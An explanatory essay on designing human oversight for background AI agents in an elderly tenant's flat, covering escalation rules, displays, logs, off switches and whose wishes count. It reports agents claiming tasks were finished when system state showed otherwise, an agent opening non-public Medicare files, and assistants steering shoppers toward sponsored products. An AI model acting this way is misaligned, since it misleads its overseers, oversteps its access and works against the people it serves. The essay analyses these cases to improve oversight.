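A thermostat gets little maintenance, but it controls only temperature, within a narrow range, and the people in the room can feel when it is wrong. Autopilots need more attention than they seem to, because trained pilots watch them and practise for failures. Even so, automation bias is a recognised problem in cockpits.

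Agents can partly meet the condition of known limits. If a simple program rejects any temperature outside 17–22°C, the heating agent's limits are as firm as a thermostat's. Within those limits, a supervisor agent can still combine actions in ways nobody listed in advance.

Testing gives people less reason to trust an agent than a lift. The best model in the simulated home described earlier often failed at simple timed requests, and no inspector would pass a lift that often stopped at the wrong floor. Even if newer models do better, the operator can replace the model overnight, and the earlier test results would then be for a system that is no longer running in the flat.

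Agents fall furthest short in making their failures visible. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* readily identified faulty code when a check failed in front of them but often missed it when no check failed, and most failures in a background system look like normal operation. Even an operator with far more resources than a household can be slow to notice them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal, and the company learned of it only in August.

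The comparison with lifts therefore holds for only some of an agent's actions. Nobody needs to watch a hallway light, because a mistake does little harm and people in the hall can see it and use the switch. Opening the front door to the wrong person is different, because no later correction can undo it. The tenant's heating falls between these cases. A temperature of 18°C is within the limits any thermostat would allow, but the tenant, who is the only person who can feel the mistake, cannot correct it.

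## How can human control be designed into a background system?

A designer can decide when the system needs the tenant's daughter to pay attention, but can't make her do so. She can set limits in advance, answer a few questions while the system runs, glance at a display, or read the records afterwards. The designer can also give the tenant a dial that works even if her daughter does none of these things.

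### Limits set in advance

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue on philosophical grounds for deciding things early. If a person reviews every action, there is little point in having an agent, but if she reviews only summaries, she learns too late about harm that builds up slowly. Their example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of items an hour for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice. The head cares about supervising her students and would have objected to this pattern, but she could not have seen it in any single refusal.

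Their remedy is a "normative agenda", which the person delegating the work writes before the agent starts. It has four kinds of content. For the tenant's flat, they might be:

- purposes, such as keeping the tenant warm and, after that, saving money
- boundaries, such as a heating range of 17–22°C
- considerations for cases the boundaries don't settle, such as that her health matters more than her bill
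- escalation triggers, such as two evenings in a row below 20°C.

The agent then works within the agenda, and the person reads the records, revises the agenda and starts the cycle again.

Baum and colleagues argue that this is still human oversight because the person influences what the system does. The daughter shapes the conditions it acts under, and the triggers bring her back at moments she chose. Baum and colleagues rely on a philosophical account of "meaningful human control", which requires a system's behaviour to change when the relevant person's reasons change. The heating agent would meet this condition if the flat became warmer when the daughter moved her mother's comfort above saving money. They also hold her answerable for harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. She would owe an explanation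 but would not necessarily deserve blame.

Writing an agenda doesn't by itself let anyone notice or correct a mistake, so the argument depends on the inspection that follows. Baum and colleagues accept this, and warn that agendas and inspection schedules can become theatre that creates an illusion of control. If the daughter fills in a settings page in October and never opens the records, she has set limits but isn't overseeing the system.

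Baum and colleagues don't demand a complete list of rules, because they accept that nobody can foresee every situation and that one new fact can reverse what a sensible rule recommends. For example, the secretary agent may decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not when the journalist is an old collaborator. An agenda that includes reasons gives the agent guidance in unforeseen cases, and each inspection reveals gaps to fix in the next revision.

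This answer works better for heating than for the front door. If a heating rule is missing, the tenant may have one cool evening before her daughter adds it, but a missing door rule may lead to a burglary. Where the first mistake could be serious, the agenda needs a default for everything it doesn't mention, and the safest default is for the system to ask before acting.

A limit also has to hold when the model would otherwise act against it. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code of twelve open-source AI companions and assistants. In an assistant called Sentient, program code holds back notifications during quiet hours. GAIA, another assistant, has only a written instruction to the model not to repeat offers the user has declined. In dylan-heartbeat, a companion add-on, the model must output a specific marker to stay silent, and anything else it writes goes straight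 to the user's phone. Users can't tell these arrangements apart in conversation. The researchers didn't run the systems, so they can't say how often a model ignores its instructions.

The 17–22°C range therefore belongs in the simple program that passes commands to the radiators. Such a program cannot check whether an action prioritises the tenant's health over her bill, so that part of the agenda depends on the model's judgement. Baum and colleagues doubt that today's agents track agendas well enough and conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until they do.

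### When the system should ask

Chase divides an ambient agent's contacts with people into three patterns: notify, question and review. The agent notifies someone when it notices something important that it can't deal with, such as low pressure in the boiler. It asks a question when it lacks a fact, such as whether the doctor has changed the tenant's dose. It requests a review when it has an action ready but needs permission. He suggests hard-coding reviews for "dangerous" actions, so that the model doesn't decide whether to ask.

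He first received these requests through Slack, a workplace messaging app, but found it easy to lose track of them. His agent inbox lists every open request, like a cross between an email inbox and a customer support queue. As of January 2025, it sorted requests only by time and served a single user. In the tenant's flat, a question about a lamp could appear above one about the front door, and nobody else would see either while the daughter was on a plane.

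*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask, also separates missing facts, such as which of two files to delete, from missing permission, such as permission to delete a file permanently. Many of its 156 scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether the agent would move a file to the Trash or delete it for good. A model that behaves the same way in both of those cases is ignoring reversibility. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and the majority label was to act in 69 and to seek approval in 71. The researchers chose contrasting cases, so the even split doesn't show how often an agent should ask in ordinary life.

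A designer can set the threshold by comparing the cost of asking with the loss that asking would probably prevent. The agent should ask if

p × s × H > c,

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *s* is the chance that the person catches the mistake, *H* is the harm it would do and *c* is the cost of interrupting her. Suppose an interruption costs 20p and the daughter catches 60% of mistakes. If dimming a lamp is wrong 5% of the time and does 10p of harm, asking saves 0.3p, so the agent should just dim it. If opening the door is wrong 1% of the time but does £5,000 of harm, asking saves £30.

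Reversibility affects *H*. If someone can undo an action, the harm lasts only until they notice and correct it. A cold bedroom is easy to warm, but the harm can still be large if nobody who can change the settings notices until morning. In practice, reversibility therefore depends on how noticeable an action's effects are to someone who can undo it.

Most published rules are simpler. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent should escalate if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a set limit. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that contact people, also has a trigger for agents that get stuck in a loop. The instructions for background agents in *SteerBench-Work* (2026) are meant to prevent needless requests. Under them, an agent should not ask merely because it is about to commit to an action, and it should continue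 if the step is internal, reversible, free and well supported by current evidence.

All three rely partly on the agent's confidence, and the agent may be confident but wrong. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that misdiagnoses a person with Alzheimer's as healthy and doesn't ask for available help. The paper calls this "missed support" and notes that people learn whether help would have made a difference only when the agent asks for it. An operator could estimate how many errors the daughter never sees by having its own staff check a random sample of the decisions the system didn't send her.

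*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the number of reviews as an optimisation problem. If *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, the expected cost per action is

(1 − a)c + a × h(1 + βa).

Here *c* is the cost of reviewing an action, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and *β* measures how much errors spread through other unreviewed actions. When *h* is less than *c*, the cost can be lowest somewhere between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing, at

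a = (c − h) ÷ (2βh).

In the book's example of a low-stakes agent, expected harm is a third of the review cost and the best value of *a* is 0.78, so people should review about a fifth of the agent's actions.

If the tenant's agents take 200 actions a day, the daughter would receive 44 requests a day. The formula assumes that a reviewer checks the last request as carefully as the first, but approval fatigue would probably set in long before the daughter finished. The formula could suit an operator with paid reviewers, and it correctly implies that people should review more when errors spread more.

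Sometimes the agent can find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can either search for a missing fact or ask a person who isn't always available. In one example, the agent should ask immediately if the penalty for asking is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. After asking, it should keep searching until the person is available or five searches have failed. The door agent could check the care agency's rota before messaging the daughter, and keep checking it while she is in a meeting.

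### Status at the edge of attention

People can check a status display when they choose, whereas an approval request interrupts them. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of calm technology to agents, starting from the observation that a task may run for hours while its user gives it only a few seconds of attention at a time.

They describe three ways to interact with a running task. In Delegate, the user states or revises a goal in words. In Adjust, she uses an existing control, such as a pause button. In Check, she reads the current state without giving an instruction. All three use the same stored record of the task, which contains its goal, constraints, current state, available actions and history. If she changes the background music to instrumental jazz, the goal changes but the pause button stays in place and works the same way.

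Orvlet, a prototype, runs on a desktop computer. Each task shrinks to a small "pill" at the edge of the screen, with a label, a status and one main button. The pill turns semi-transparent after three seconds without activity, and pointing at it opens a card with more controls. If the agent needs information, a question appears at the edge of the screen without taking over the keyboard, and stays there until the user reads or dismisses it.

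Jin and colleagues report no user study. They show Orvlet playing music, counting down to a break, fetching a software project's popularity count and comparing share prices, and little would go wrong if someone missed any of these. It is therefore unknown whether people notice a faded pill when something important has changed. The researchers also worry that a small display may hide rare but necessary decisions, and that several reasonable requests may arrive at once.

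A flat could have a small display beside the thermostat that shows "18°C until 8, power is expensive" and has plus and minus buttons. The tenant could then check the heating and adjust the temperature, neither of which she can do now.

The proposal requires the display to show what the system has observed, so it should give the measured temperature and not just the requested one, and to indicate when that information is missing. It also requires each control to always do the same thing. If the plus button warmed the room in the afternoon but only sent a request to the daughter in the evening, the tenant might press it and wait for heat that never came.

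### Records that people may choose not to read

Some people deliberately leave their agents' records unread. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten people who had built or modified AI companions that could remember them and, in many cases, act between conversations. One woman went to considerable trouble to connect an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals without her seeing the letters. Another rarely interfered with what her companion wrote in its diaries. Both saw this as respecting a partner. But when the second woman's companion revealed her occupation in a forum post, she told it to delete and revise what it had written.

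The researchers propose "protective visibility". Users needn't review what an agent writes for itself, but they should always be able to inspect and correct two kinds of activity. One is anything the system records about the user, including its inferences, later revisions and what a request to forget actually removes. The other is any action with consequences outside the user's relationship with the agent, such as a purchase, a public post or a message to someone else. The pen pals, for example, were real people who received letters that the woman who had connected the email tool chose not to read.

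Ten women recruited through one social media platform are a narrow basis for a general rule. Nine of them described their companions as romantic partners, and few people feel that way about a heating agent. The tenant's daughter could still have a good reason not to look at a full log, because it would show when her mother gets up, who visits her and whether she takes her pills. Protective visibility suits this situation because it requires certain records to be available without requiring anyone to read them all.

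The code that Feng and colleagues examined shows why records about people need this protection. GAIA accepts only the user's own statements as evidence about her, so that the assistant's guesses aren't recorded as facts. Such a rule would have kept HearthNet's guess about the lighting from being recorded as a request. Miru, a companion app, does store the model's impressions of the user. Leon, another assistant, keeps deleted records for a retention period before removing them permanently.

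Making the log available is not enough if it contains 30,000 decisions a day. Baum and colleagues reject a system that produces a million machine-readable justifications that no human can read, even if every one is correct. The daughter would learn more from a weekly line such as "below 20°C on five evenings, 14 hours in total". She couldn't see this pattern in any single entry, and the same is true of the pattern in the students' declined meetings.

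The temperatures in that summary should come from a thermometer, not from the agent's account of what it did. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tested live agents for weaknesses, and some agents reported finishing tasks when the system's state showed they hadn't.

### Undo, delay and switches

After a mistake, control depends on what people can still change. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, points out that if an agent asks only after taking an irreversible action, the exchange is "notification rather than control". To have a real alternative, a person must be able to examine the evidence, reject or change the plan, pause it, withdraw the agent's access and restore a safe state.

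Software makes some of this easy. Chase's users can go back and change an agent's earlier step because his company's software saves the agent's state as it runs. He called this "time travel" in his Sequoia Capital talk. But it restores only what the software saved, and Zhu and Cai note that there is no general physical equivalent. If the daughter resets the supervisor to five o'clock, its records return to five o'clock but the bedroom is still at 18°C. Undoing the change means heating the room again, which takes time and costs money.

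Designers can make more actions reversible. An agent can move files to the Trash instead of deleting them, or order from a shop that accepts cancellations. It can give a visitor a door code that expires in an hour instead of a permanent one, although that doesn't undo anything the visitor does inside.

A delay before an irreversible act gives people a chance to object. It fails if nobody sees the notice, because the system then treats silence as consent. The delay itself can also cause harm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build, defend and test software, compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If there isn't enough time, people can't approve each action, so designers must either let the system act under other safeguards or leave the action to people. For example, a care worker can't wait on the doorstep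 for 40 minutes because the daughter who must approve the visit is on a train in a tunnel.

Manual controls matter most when the software has failed. Zhu and Cai argue that emergency stops, and interlocks that physically block dangerous movements, should keep working even if the model, the network or the coordinating software fails. They propose this as a research priority for robots and laboratory equipment, not as a finding from trials in homes. The principle is easy to apply at home, since a radiator valve that turns by hand and a lock that accepts a metal key work without a supervisor agent.

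A manual control also has to override the agents. If the tenant turned the dial to 21°C, agents that run every 20 seconds, like those in Rangila's design, could put it back to 18°C on their next run. The thermostat could prevent this by holding her setting and rejecting the agents' commands until the next morning.

Designers of an off switch have to decide what each device should do once the agents have stopped. Baum and colleagues quote the European Union's AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems refer to a stop button that brings the system to "a halt in a safe state". In the tenant's flat, this could mean that an ordinary thermostat holds 20°C and the front door stays locked from the outside but opens by hand from the inside. The medicine reminder cannot safely go silent, so switching off the agents should alert the care worker that the reminders have stopped.

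The switch must also cancel scheduled commands, or a command to lower the heating at ten o'clock might still run after the agents are switched off. It should block the agents' access to the devices directly, because a faulty supervisor might not respond to a request to stop. An off switch that makes the flat cold is a poor safeguard because people will hesitate to use it.

### Testing whether the controls work

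A company could install all of these controls without knowing whether anyone would catch a mistake. Zhu and Cai argue that having an approval button doesn't show that oversight is happening, partly because the errors a person can see depend on where in the process they review the work. Someone who approves a plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later command, and someone who sees hundreds of commands may miss an important one.

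They say that a test of oversight should measure:

- whether people detect a problem
- how well they intervene
- how long it takes
- how much mental effort it requires
- whether the system recovers.

They also recommend planting errors and measuring how supervision changes when people are tired or have several agents to watch. After an incident, the people involved should be able to work out who was responsible.

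With the family's agreement, the operator of the tenant's flat could lower the bedroom temperature by one degree, deliberately leave out the command to restore it, and record who noticed, what they did and when the room was warm again. If the daughter took five hours to notice in her app and the tenant took 40 minutes to notice on the wall display, the display would be the better safeguard, even if the app had more features. The operator should plant such errors rarely, so that people don't start looking out for them.

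Zhu and Cai also want operators to count the tasks their systems attempt, and how many of those the systems decline or escalate and how many are corrected or reversed by people. A low number of corrections can mean that the system makes few mistakes or that nobody is checking. Planted errors help distinguish the two, because the operator knows how many there were to find.

### Eight actions in the tenant's flat

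*Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists five properties that determine how far to automate an action: how severe a mistake would be, how reversible the action is, how much time there is for review, whether something independent of the model can check the result, and whether an outsider could manipulate the information the action is based on. The paper describes reversibility as the most important.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that could enforce the sorting. The gate first blocks every forbidden action, then allows the listed low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. If the categories are too broad, the gate blocks harmless actions, and if they are too narrow, somebody has to keep maintaining them. "Heating" is too broad for the flat, because changing the temperature by one degree for an hour and by three degrees all night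 need different rules.

The properties conflict in the case of the regular care worker. Letting her in is irreversible, but leaving her outside would deprive the tenant of care. The agency's rota and her personal code both help to confirm who she is. For a substitute, the system should ask the daughter as soon as the agency changes the rota, before the substitute arrives.

An agent banned from unlocking the door for strangers would also keep out an ambulance crew if the tenant had collapsed. A key safe outside, with a code held by people the crew can call, would let the crew in without giving the agent the power to make exceptions.

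The table is a judgement about this flat with its current manual controls. It also assumes the daughter and her mother would give the same answer when the system asks.

| Action | Rule | Main reason | What people can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim the hall lamp | Act | Anyone in the hall can see a mistake | Use the wall switch |
| Return the bedroom to its target temperature after a failed command | Act | This restores a setting the household chose | Turn the dial |
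| Lower the heating by 1°C for an hour, to no less than 20°C | Act and report | The harm is small once but can add up | Turn the dial, or limit the hours per week |
| Let in the regular care worker at her usual time | Act and report | Delay would leave the tenant without care | Cancel the care worker's code |
| Lower the heating below 20°C | Ask first | The cold could harm the tenant before anyone else notices | Refuse, or not answer, and the flat stays warm |
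| Let in a substitute care worker | Ask first | The system has no record of earlier visits | Phone the agency; without an answer, the tenant can open the door herself |
| Cancel a medicine reminder | Never | Nobody may notice a reminder that doesn't come | The daughter or care worker can change the schedule |
| Unlock the door for a stranger | Never | Nobody can undo it, and a stranger can lie to the system | The tenant can open the door, or a crew can use the key safe |

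## Whose wishes does the supervisor follow when several people are affected?

The rules for the tenant's flat assumed that she and her daughter would give the same answer whenever the system asked, but they may not. The tenant wants to be warm. Her daughter wants a camera in the living room to check that her mother hasn't fallen. The landlord wants less heating used, because low bills make the flat easier to let and his heating equipment lasts longer. The company that runs the service would like data about the household, or a chance to sell them something.

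The supervisor agent can't satisfy everyone, so somebody has to decide whose wishes count for more. That decision often looks technical. HearthNet's supervisor ranked an explicit request above a schedule, and Rangila and colleagues ranked health above energy. These rankings apply to considerations rather than people, so they don't determine whether "energy" means the tenant's savings or the landlord's.

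Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, put the problem in a general form. Each person gets some benefit *U* from an action and has a weight *w*, and the agent picks the permitted action with the highest total:

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Suppose 21°C is worth 10 points to the tenant, 5 to her daughter and 3 to the landlord, while 18°C is worth 2, 6 and 8. With equal weights, 21°C wins by 18 points to 16. If the landlord's wishes count double, 18°C wins by 24 to 21. These numbers are invented, but in any such scheme whoever sets the weights largely decides how warm the tenant will be.

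The formula also allows firm limits, because the agent chooses only among permitted actions. If the policy lets only the tenant authorise a camera, no benefit to her daughter can outweigh her refusal.

### Who ends up in control

In most homes nobody decides how to weight each person's wishes, and control goes to whoever installed the devices. Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, observed that the more technically skilled people in a home could use more of the home's functions, knew more about what the devices and the other occupants were doing, and could restrict what others used. Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call the people who add new functions "pilot users" and everyone else "passenger users".

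Better permission settings may not solve the problem if households don't use them. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, built an app with such settings and tested it for a month in seven households around Seattle. It gave each person an account as an administrator, a child or a guest. It could limit control of a device to people nearby, and let someone without access ask for permission. Most households experimented for a few days and then settled on the least restrictive settings, because they trusted each other and wanted to be able to turn off a forgotten light from anywhere. Only one group of roommates kept any restrictions, on their bedroom lights, and none of them ever tried to control another's lights.

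This is fairly good evidence that people who get on well don't need elaborate permissions for lamps. But the study left out abusive relationships and short-term rentals, and the volunteers had picked devices they were comfortable with. Control was still uneven. After one woman's husband caused confusion by pairing some devices several times, she gave him a child's account, which didn't let him change permissions. She also wanted the nanny to be able to control devices only while she was in the house, but never gave her an account because it seemed too much effort.

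Newer studies find similar gaps. One man in *Control in Context* (2026) said his wife couldn't change a routine he had added in one manufacturer's app. He could see his thermostat's history in one app but not in another, so what an occupant can find out may depend on which app she has. *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of Taiwanese families, notes that many smart home systems build in a fixed idea of efficiency and give people who live together little help when they disagree or their circumstances change. The tenant with a chest infection has this problem if the system still treats a cool flat as efficient.

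### Workers, guests and tenants

People who don't belong to the household usually have even less say. For *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK, including nannies. All of them were worried about cameras in their employers' homes. One had worked in a house with cameras in her bedroom. Another described a camera that could detect crying and turned towards her while she was holding the baby. Some feared that employers would use the software's alerts to judge their performance, for example by checking how quickly they had responded when it detected crying.

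The same woman found a previous worker's name still stored in her employer's smart speaker and wondered what the system would keep about her after she left. One worker said that the agencies that placed workers took 20–30% of their first month's salary but mostly listened to the employers. Some migrant workers felt unable to refuse a placement with intrusive monitoring because they might lose their job or their visa.

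Many also saw that footage could show they had done their job well or settle a dispute, and one who worked for a government official said that more than 20 cameras made her feel completely safe. The researchers heard from 18 people and didn't interview employers or inspect any devices, but these accounts are still useful evidence of how it feels to work under settings that someone else controls.

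The studies that He and colleagues review suggest that guests' willingness to share data depends partly on how much they trust the device's owner, and that guests often worry more about cameras in other people's homes than in their own. Owners were more reluctant to tell domestic workers about their devices than to tell friends or family. Zeng and Roesner describe earlier research that found residents who didn't know that cameras were automatically sending notifications to their landlord.

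The care worker lets herself into the tenant's flat with a personal code every day. If the daughter can read the door agent's log, she can see when the care worker arrives and leaves, whether or not anyone meant to monitor the care worker. Pattnaik, Li and Nurse (2024) point out in *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* that most research on shared homes has concerned families, so there is less evidence about unrelated people who live together.

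### When an abusive partner holds the account

Zeng and Roesner summarise earlier research which found that abusive partners may have total control over a smart home. Some have harassed their victims with remote commands disguised as automatic behaviour. Background AI could make that disguise more convincing. In a home where agents adjust the heating and lights all day, a victim may not know whether the supervisor made a change on its own or because her partner told it to.

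In research cited by He and colleagues, Stephenson and colleagues studied survivors of domestic violence and identified obstacles to detecting and stopping abuse in smart homes. Many of these obstacles came from shared ownership, weak legal and practical support, and devices that are hard to understand.

A supervisor agent that follows the account holder doesn't protect a victim whose abuser holds the account. The abuser's command comes from the right account and complies with the policy, so it passes every check. A log that names the person behind each command would help a victim show what had happened, but the abuser could also use it to see when she gets up and goes out. Zeng and Roesner designed their app for cooperative households and didn't try to defend against a determined abuser, so designers can't use their results to decide which records would be safe.

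### Five rules, tried on the flat

The simplest rule is that the account holder decides. This makes responsibility clear, and the company already knows who the account holder is. In the tenant's flat, the rule lets the daughter, as account holder, put a camera in the living room while her mother objects. The daughter may be acting out of love, but her mother, who would be on camera all day, has no say in the decision.

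The person most affected could decide instead. The tenant would then choose the temperature of her own home and could refuse the camera. But if she agreed to the camera, it would also film the care worker for an hour every day. The tenant would still count as the most affected because she spends far more time in the room, so her wishes would override the care worker's in every such decision, including whether to record the care worker on the job.

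Under a third rule, the supervisor follows the latest request, as an ordinary thermostat dial does. This is easy to understand when everyone is in the room. But if the tenant turns the heating up at ten and goes to bed, her daughter can turn it down from a phone at eleven. An energy agent that runs all night has an even bigger advantage, because it can make requests while everyone is asleep.

Letting safety override everything works well for fire and gas, which is how Rangila and colleagues use it, but badly when someone stretches the meaning of safety. The daughter could argue for a camera in the living room because her mother might fall there, and then for one in the bathroom because a fall is more likely there. Each argument is reasonable, but accepting every argument like this would lead to a camera in every room.

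The system could also ask, but it has to choose whom to ask. If it asks only the daughter, she still decides. If it asks both women and they disagree, it still needs a rule to break the tie. If it accepts the first answer, the daughter will usually win because she has the app on her phone. *AI For Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) proposes generative AI as a neutral intermediary that could simplify settings for people with less technical skill. It also warns that skilled users might exploit their expertise to override shared decisions.

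No single rule works for the whole flat, so dividing authority by subject makes more sense. Yang and colleagues tested models on a fixed ranking of people but call it "not a recommendation". They think authority should come from an explicit policy based on ownership, delegation and consent, and that people should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

For the flat, such a policy could let the tenant choose the temperature within a safe range, since she feels the cold and pays for the power. The landlord could set limits to protect his equipment, but not choose the temperature within them. Using a camera would require the tenant's consent, and also the care worker's during visits. The daughter could manage the subscription and receive alerts that her mother had agreed to. If the tenant became too confused to decide, someone would need legal authority to decide for her, and holding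 the account shouldn't be enough to give them that authority.

### Can a model keep to the ranking?

A fair policy helps little if the supervisor's model doesn't follow it. Yang and colleagues gave 26 models conflicting instructions from simulated coworkers with different levels of authority. In one example, a chief executive orders that development of a new model stop, while an engineer asks to continue. The models had to choose which instructions to follow, and lost points for accepting wrong ones or rejecting right ones.

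Gemini 3 Pro scored 97 out of 100, with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol close behind, but the median score was about 79. Newer models didn't always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored 95, but its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 57. Models also carried out the chosen instructions less accurately when people disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 94% to 87%.

Part of the difficulty is how models receive messages. Developers train most of them to serve one user, so the researchers had to put everyone's words into a single user's message, with labels showing who had said what. The tenant and her daughter would both be "the user", distinguished only by their labels.

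The models also had to keep confidential records from people who weren't entitled to them, some of whom lied about their authority. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy, but only 60 for helping people who were entitled to the information. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91 by the tenth. An operator that wanted to keep the tenant's camera or health records private would do better to have a simple program check who is asking, as with the heating limits. These tests used invented office workers, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would make mistakes with a family.

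### The company's own interest

The operator is in the ranking too, though few households would think to list it. Suppose a power company pays the operator for every flat that uses less electricity at five o'clock. The operator then earns more when the tenant's heating goes down. It could lower the heating without breaking any of her rules by telling the supervisor to choose the lower of two temperatures whenever both are allowed.

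Shopping assistants have made such conflicts easier to see. Amazon's shopping agent can suggest products by text message, including sponsored ones, according to Digiday's *Amazon's shopping agent now takes orders by text*. Purchases that the agent completes on its own are free of advertising. This is a sensible distinction, since a customer who is choosing can at least compare the options. Amazon doesn't charge advertisers for the sponsored suggestions yet, so it has had little commercial pressure to abandon the distinction.

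A high place on an assistant's list is probably valuable. *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that increase for Amazon's television devices. *Amazon says customers make three times more purchases on Alexa+* (Modern Retail) gives the company's own comparison with the older Alexa. Both figures suggest that steering users would be profitable, but neither shows that Amazon does it, because a better assistant would also make better suggestions and complete more orders.

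An assistant can also influence a choice without changing the order of its recommendations. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to study an assistant that picks its questions to favour a sponsored product. If the sponsored heater warms a room quickly but costs a lot to run, the assistant asks how quickly the tenant wants to be warm and never asks about running costs. She answers truthfully, and the part of the system that makes the recommendation follows her answer but has no information about the sponsor. The paper doesn't claim to measure harm to real customers.

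Users can sometimes protect themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), adding a short instruction to the user's request removed the effect of sponsorship in all twelve models tested, with an exception for harmful sponsored products. With background AI, nobody types a request, so there is nowhere to add the instruction. The daughter could put it in the system's standing rules, if she knew she needed it. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that, as of May 2026, AI assistants with advertising mostly used clearly labelled sponsored units, but a radiator has nowhere to show such a label.

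### Should an agent be loyal, and to whom?

Some legal scholars would apply the duty of loyalty to these conflicts. This duty requires a human agent to act for the benefit of the person they represent, called the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies it to AI agents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that loyalty requires more than helpfulness. An agent could find the tenant a good heater and still be disloyal if it passed over a better one that earned its operator less. The paper suggests that Amazon may have to show that its shopping agent doesn't favour Amazon's own goods.

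In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that conversational agents, which today have no duty of loyalty to their users, should meet the same standard as doctors and lawyers. They would have to act in the user's best interests, disclose conflicts of interest and keep private information private. He answers the objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty by arguing that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy it. He wants the agent to behave like an adviser, who might warn someone about vaping but would still answer the question. This is also his response to critics who may fear an agent that refuses whatever it considers unhealthy.

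His argument depends on agents seeming human and presenting themselves as advisers, so it applies better to a talking assistant on a kitchen shelf than to a supervisor that silently turns down a radiator. But he also quotes an older reason for such duties, that one party can take advantage of the other. That reason applies well to the silent supervisor, because the tenant can't inspect its decisions or easily replace it.

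Loyalty to the user could still leave the tenant worse off. Her daughter set up the system and gives it instructions, so the daughter looks like the principal, and a perfectly loyal agent would give her access to the camera. To protect the tenant, the agent must owe a duty to her directly. Guardians already have a similar legal duty to act in a child's interests, whoever pays the bills, but an 81-year-old who can make her own decisions needs an agent that listens to her more than one that decides what is good for her.

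### The case for the operator's control

Operators have good reasons to keep some power for themselves. If a software fault stops the heating, the tenant needs one company to be responsible, so that she doesn't have to work out whether her daughter, the landlord or the maker of a worker agent was to blame. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that clearer rules on liability would help companies as well as their users. The operator also has to be able to fix security flaws in every home, including those where the account holder ignores update messages.

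Some safety limits work only if no user can remove them. A minimum temperature stops a daughter who worries too much about money from turning the tenant's heating down too far, and a recording light that can't be switched off gives people some protection from an abusive partner. An agent that always obeyed its account holder would remove both limits if asked.

The same powers would let the operator put its own interests first. *AI Agents and the Law* warns that a company may give an agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's, and that a developer's idea of harmlessness can also make the agent less loyal to the user. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) recommends having one assistant serve the buyer and a separate agent openly sell for a merchant.

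A home system could similarly separate safety limits from commercial instructions and publish both. The tenant could easily accept a minimum of 17°C that nobody in her family can lower. She would have good reason to object if the system had instructions to choose 18°C over 21°C because that earns the operator more money.

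## What do people know about the AI acting on them, and what does not knowing cost them?

The tenant can object to an instruction that favours the operator only if she knows about it, and she may not even know that software sets the temperature. Many people don't recognise AI in products they use every week, and they know far less about systems nobody has mentioned to them.

### What surveys can measure

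*Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults, conducted in December 2022. Each of the survey's six multiple-choice questions offered four answers, one of which involved AI, and a "not sure" option. In one question, the choices were a fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep, a thermometer, a home Covid test and a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood.

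People recognised AI most often in the fitness tracker (68%) and least often in spam filters (51%). Between 57% and 65% recognised it in customer service chatbots, product recommendations, cameras that recognise faces and personalised playlists. Only 30% of people got all six right, and 31% got two or fewer. Among people aged 65 and over, 18% got all six right and 44% got two or fewer.

These scores probably flatter the public. Someone who guesses among four answers is right a quarter of the time. If everyone who didn't know about spam filters had guessed, the share who really knew would be

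(0.51 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 35%.

Some people chose "not sure" instead of guessing, so the true share is probably between 35% and 51%. People could also tell from the question that one of the answers used AI, a hint they don't get when an email fails to arrive.

Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* describes a Gallup survey of nearly 4,000 American adults in November and December 2024. Gallup defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence" and asked whether people had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days. Of those surveyed, 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% weren't sure. Gallup then asked about six kinds of product that commonly use AI, including weather apps, streaming services and online shops, and found that 99% had used at least one that week and 83% at least four.

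Maese concludes that 64% of Americans don't realise they use AI. Part of this gap comes from differing definitions of AI, since someone who checks the weather may reasonably think they used a forecast, even if AI produced it. That explanation is less convincing for voice assistants such as Alexa or Siri, which 35% of the people who said they hadn't used AI had used that week.

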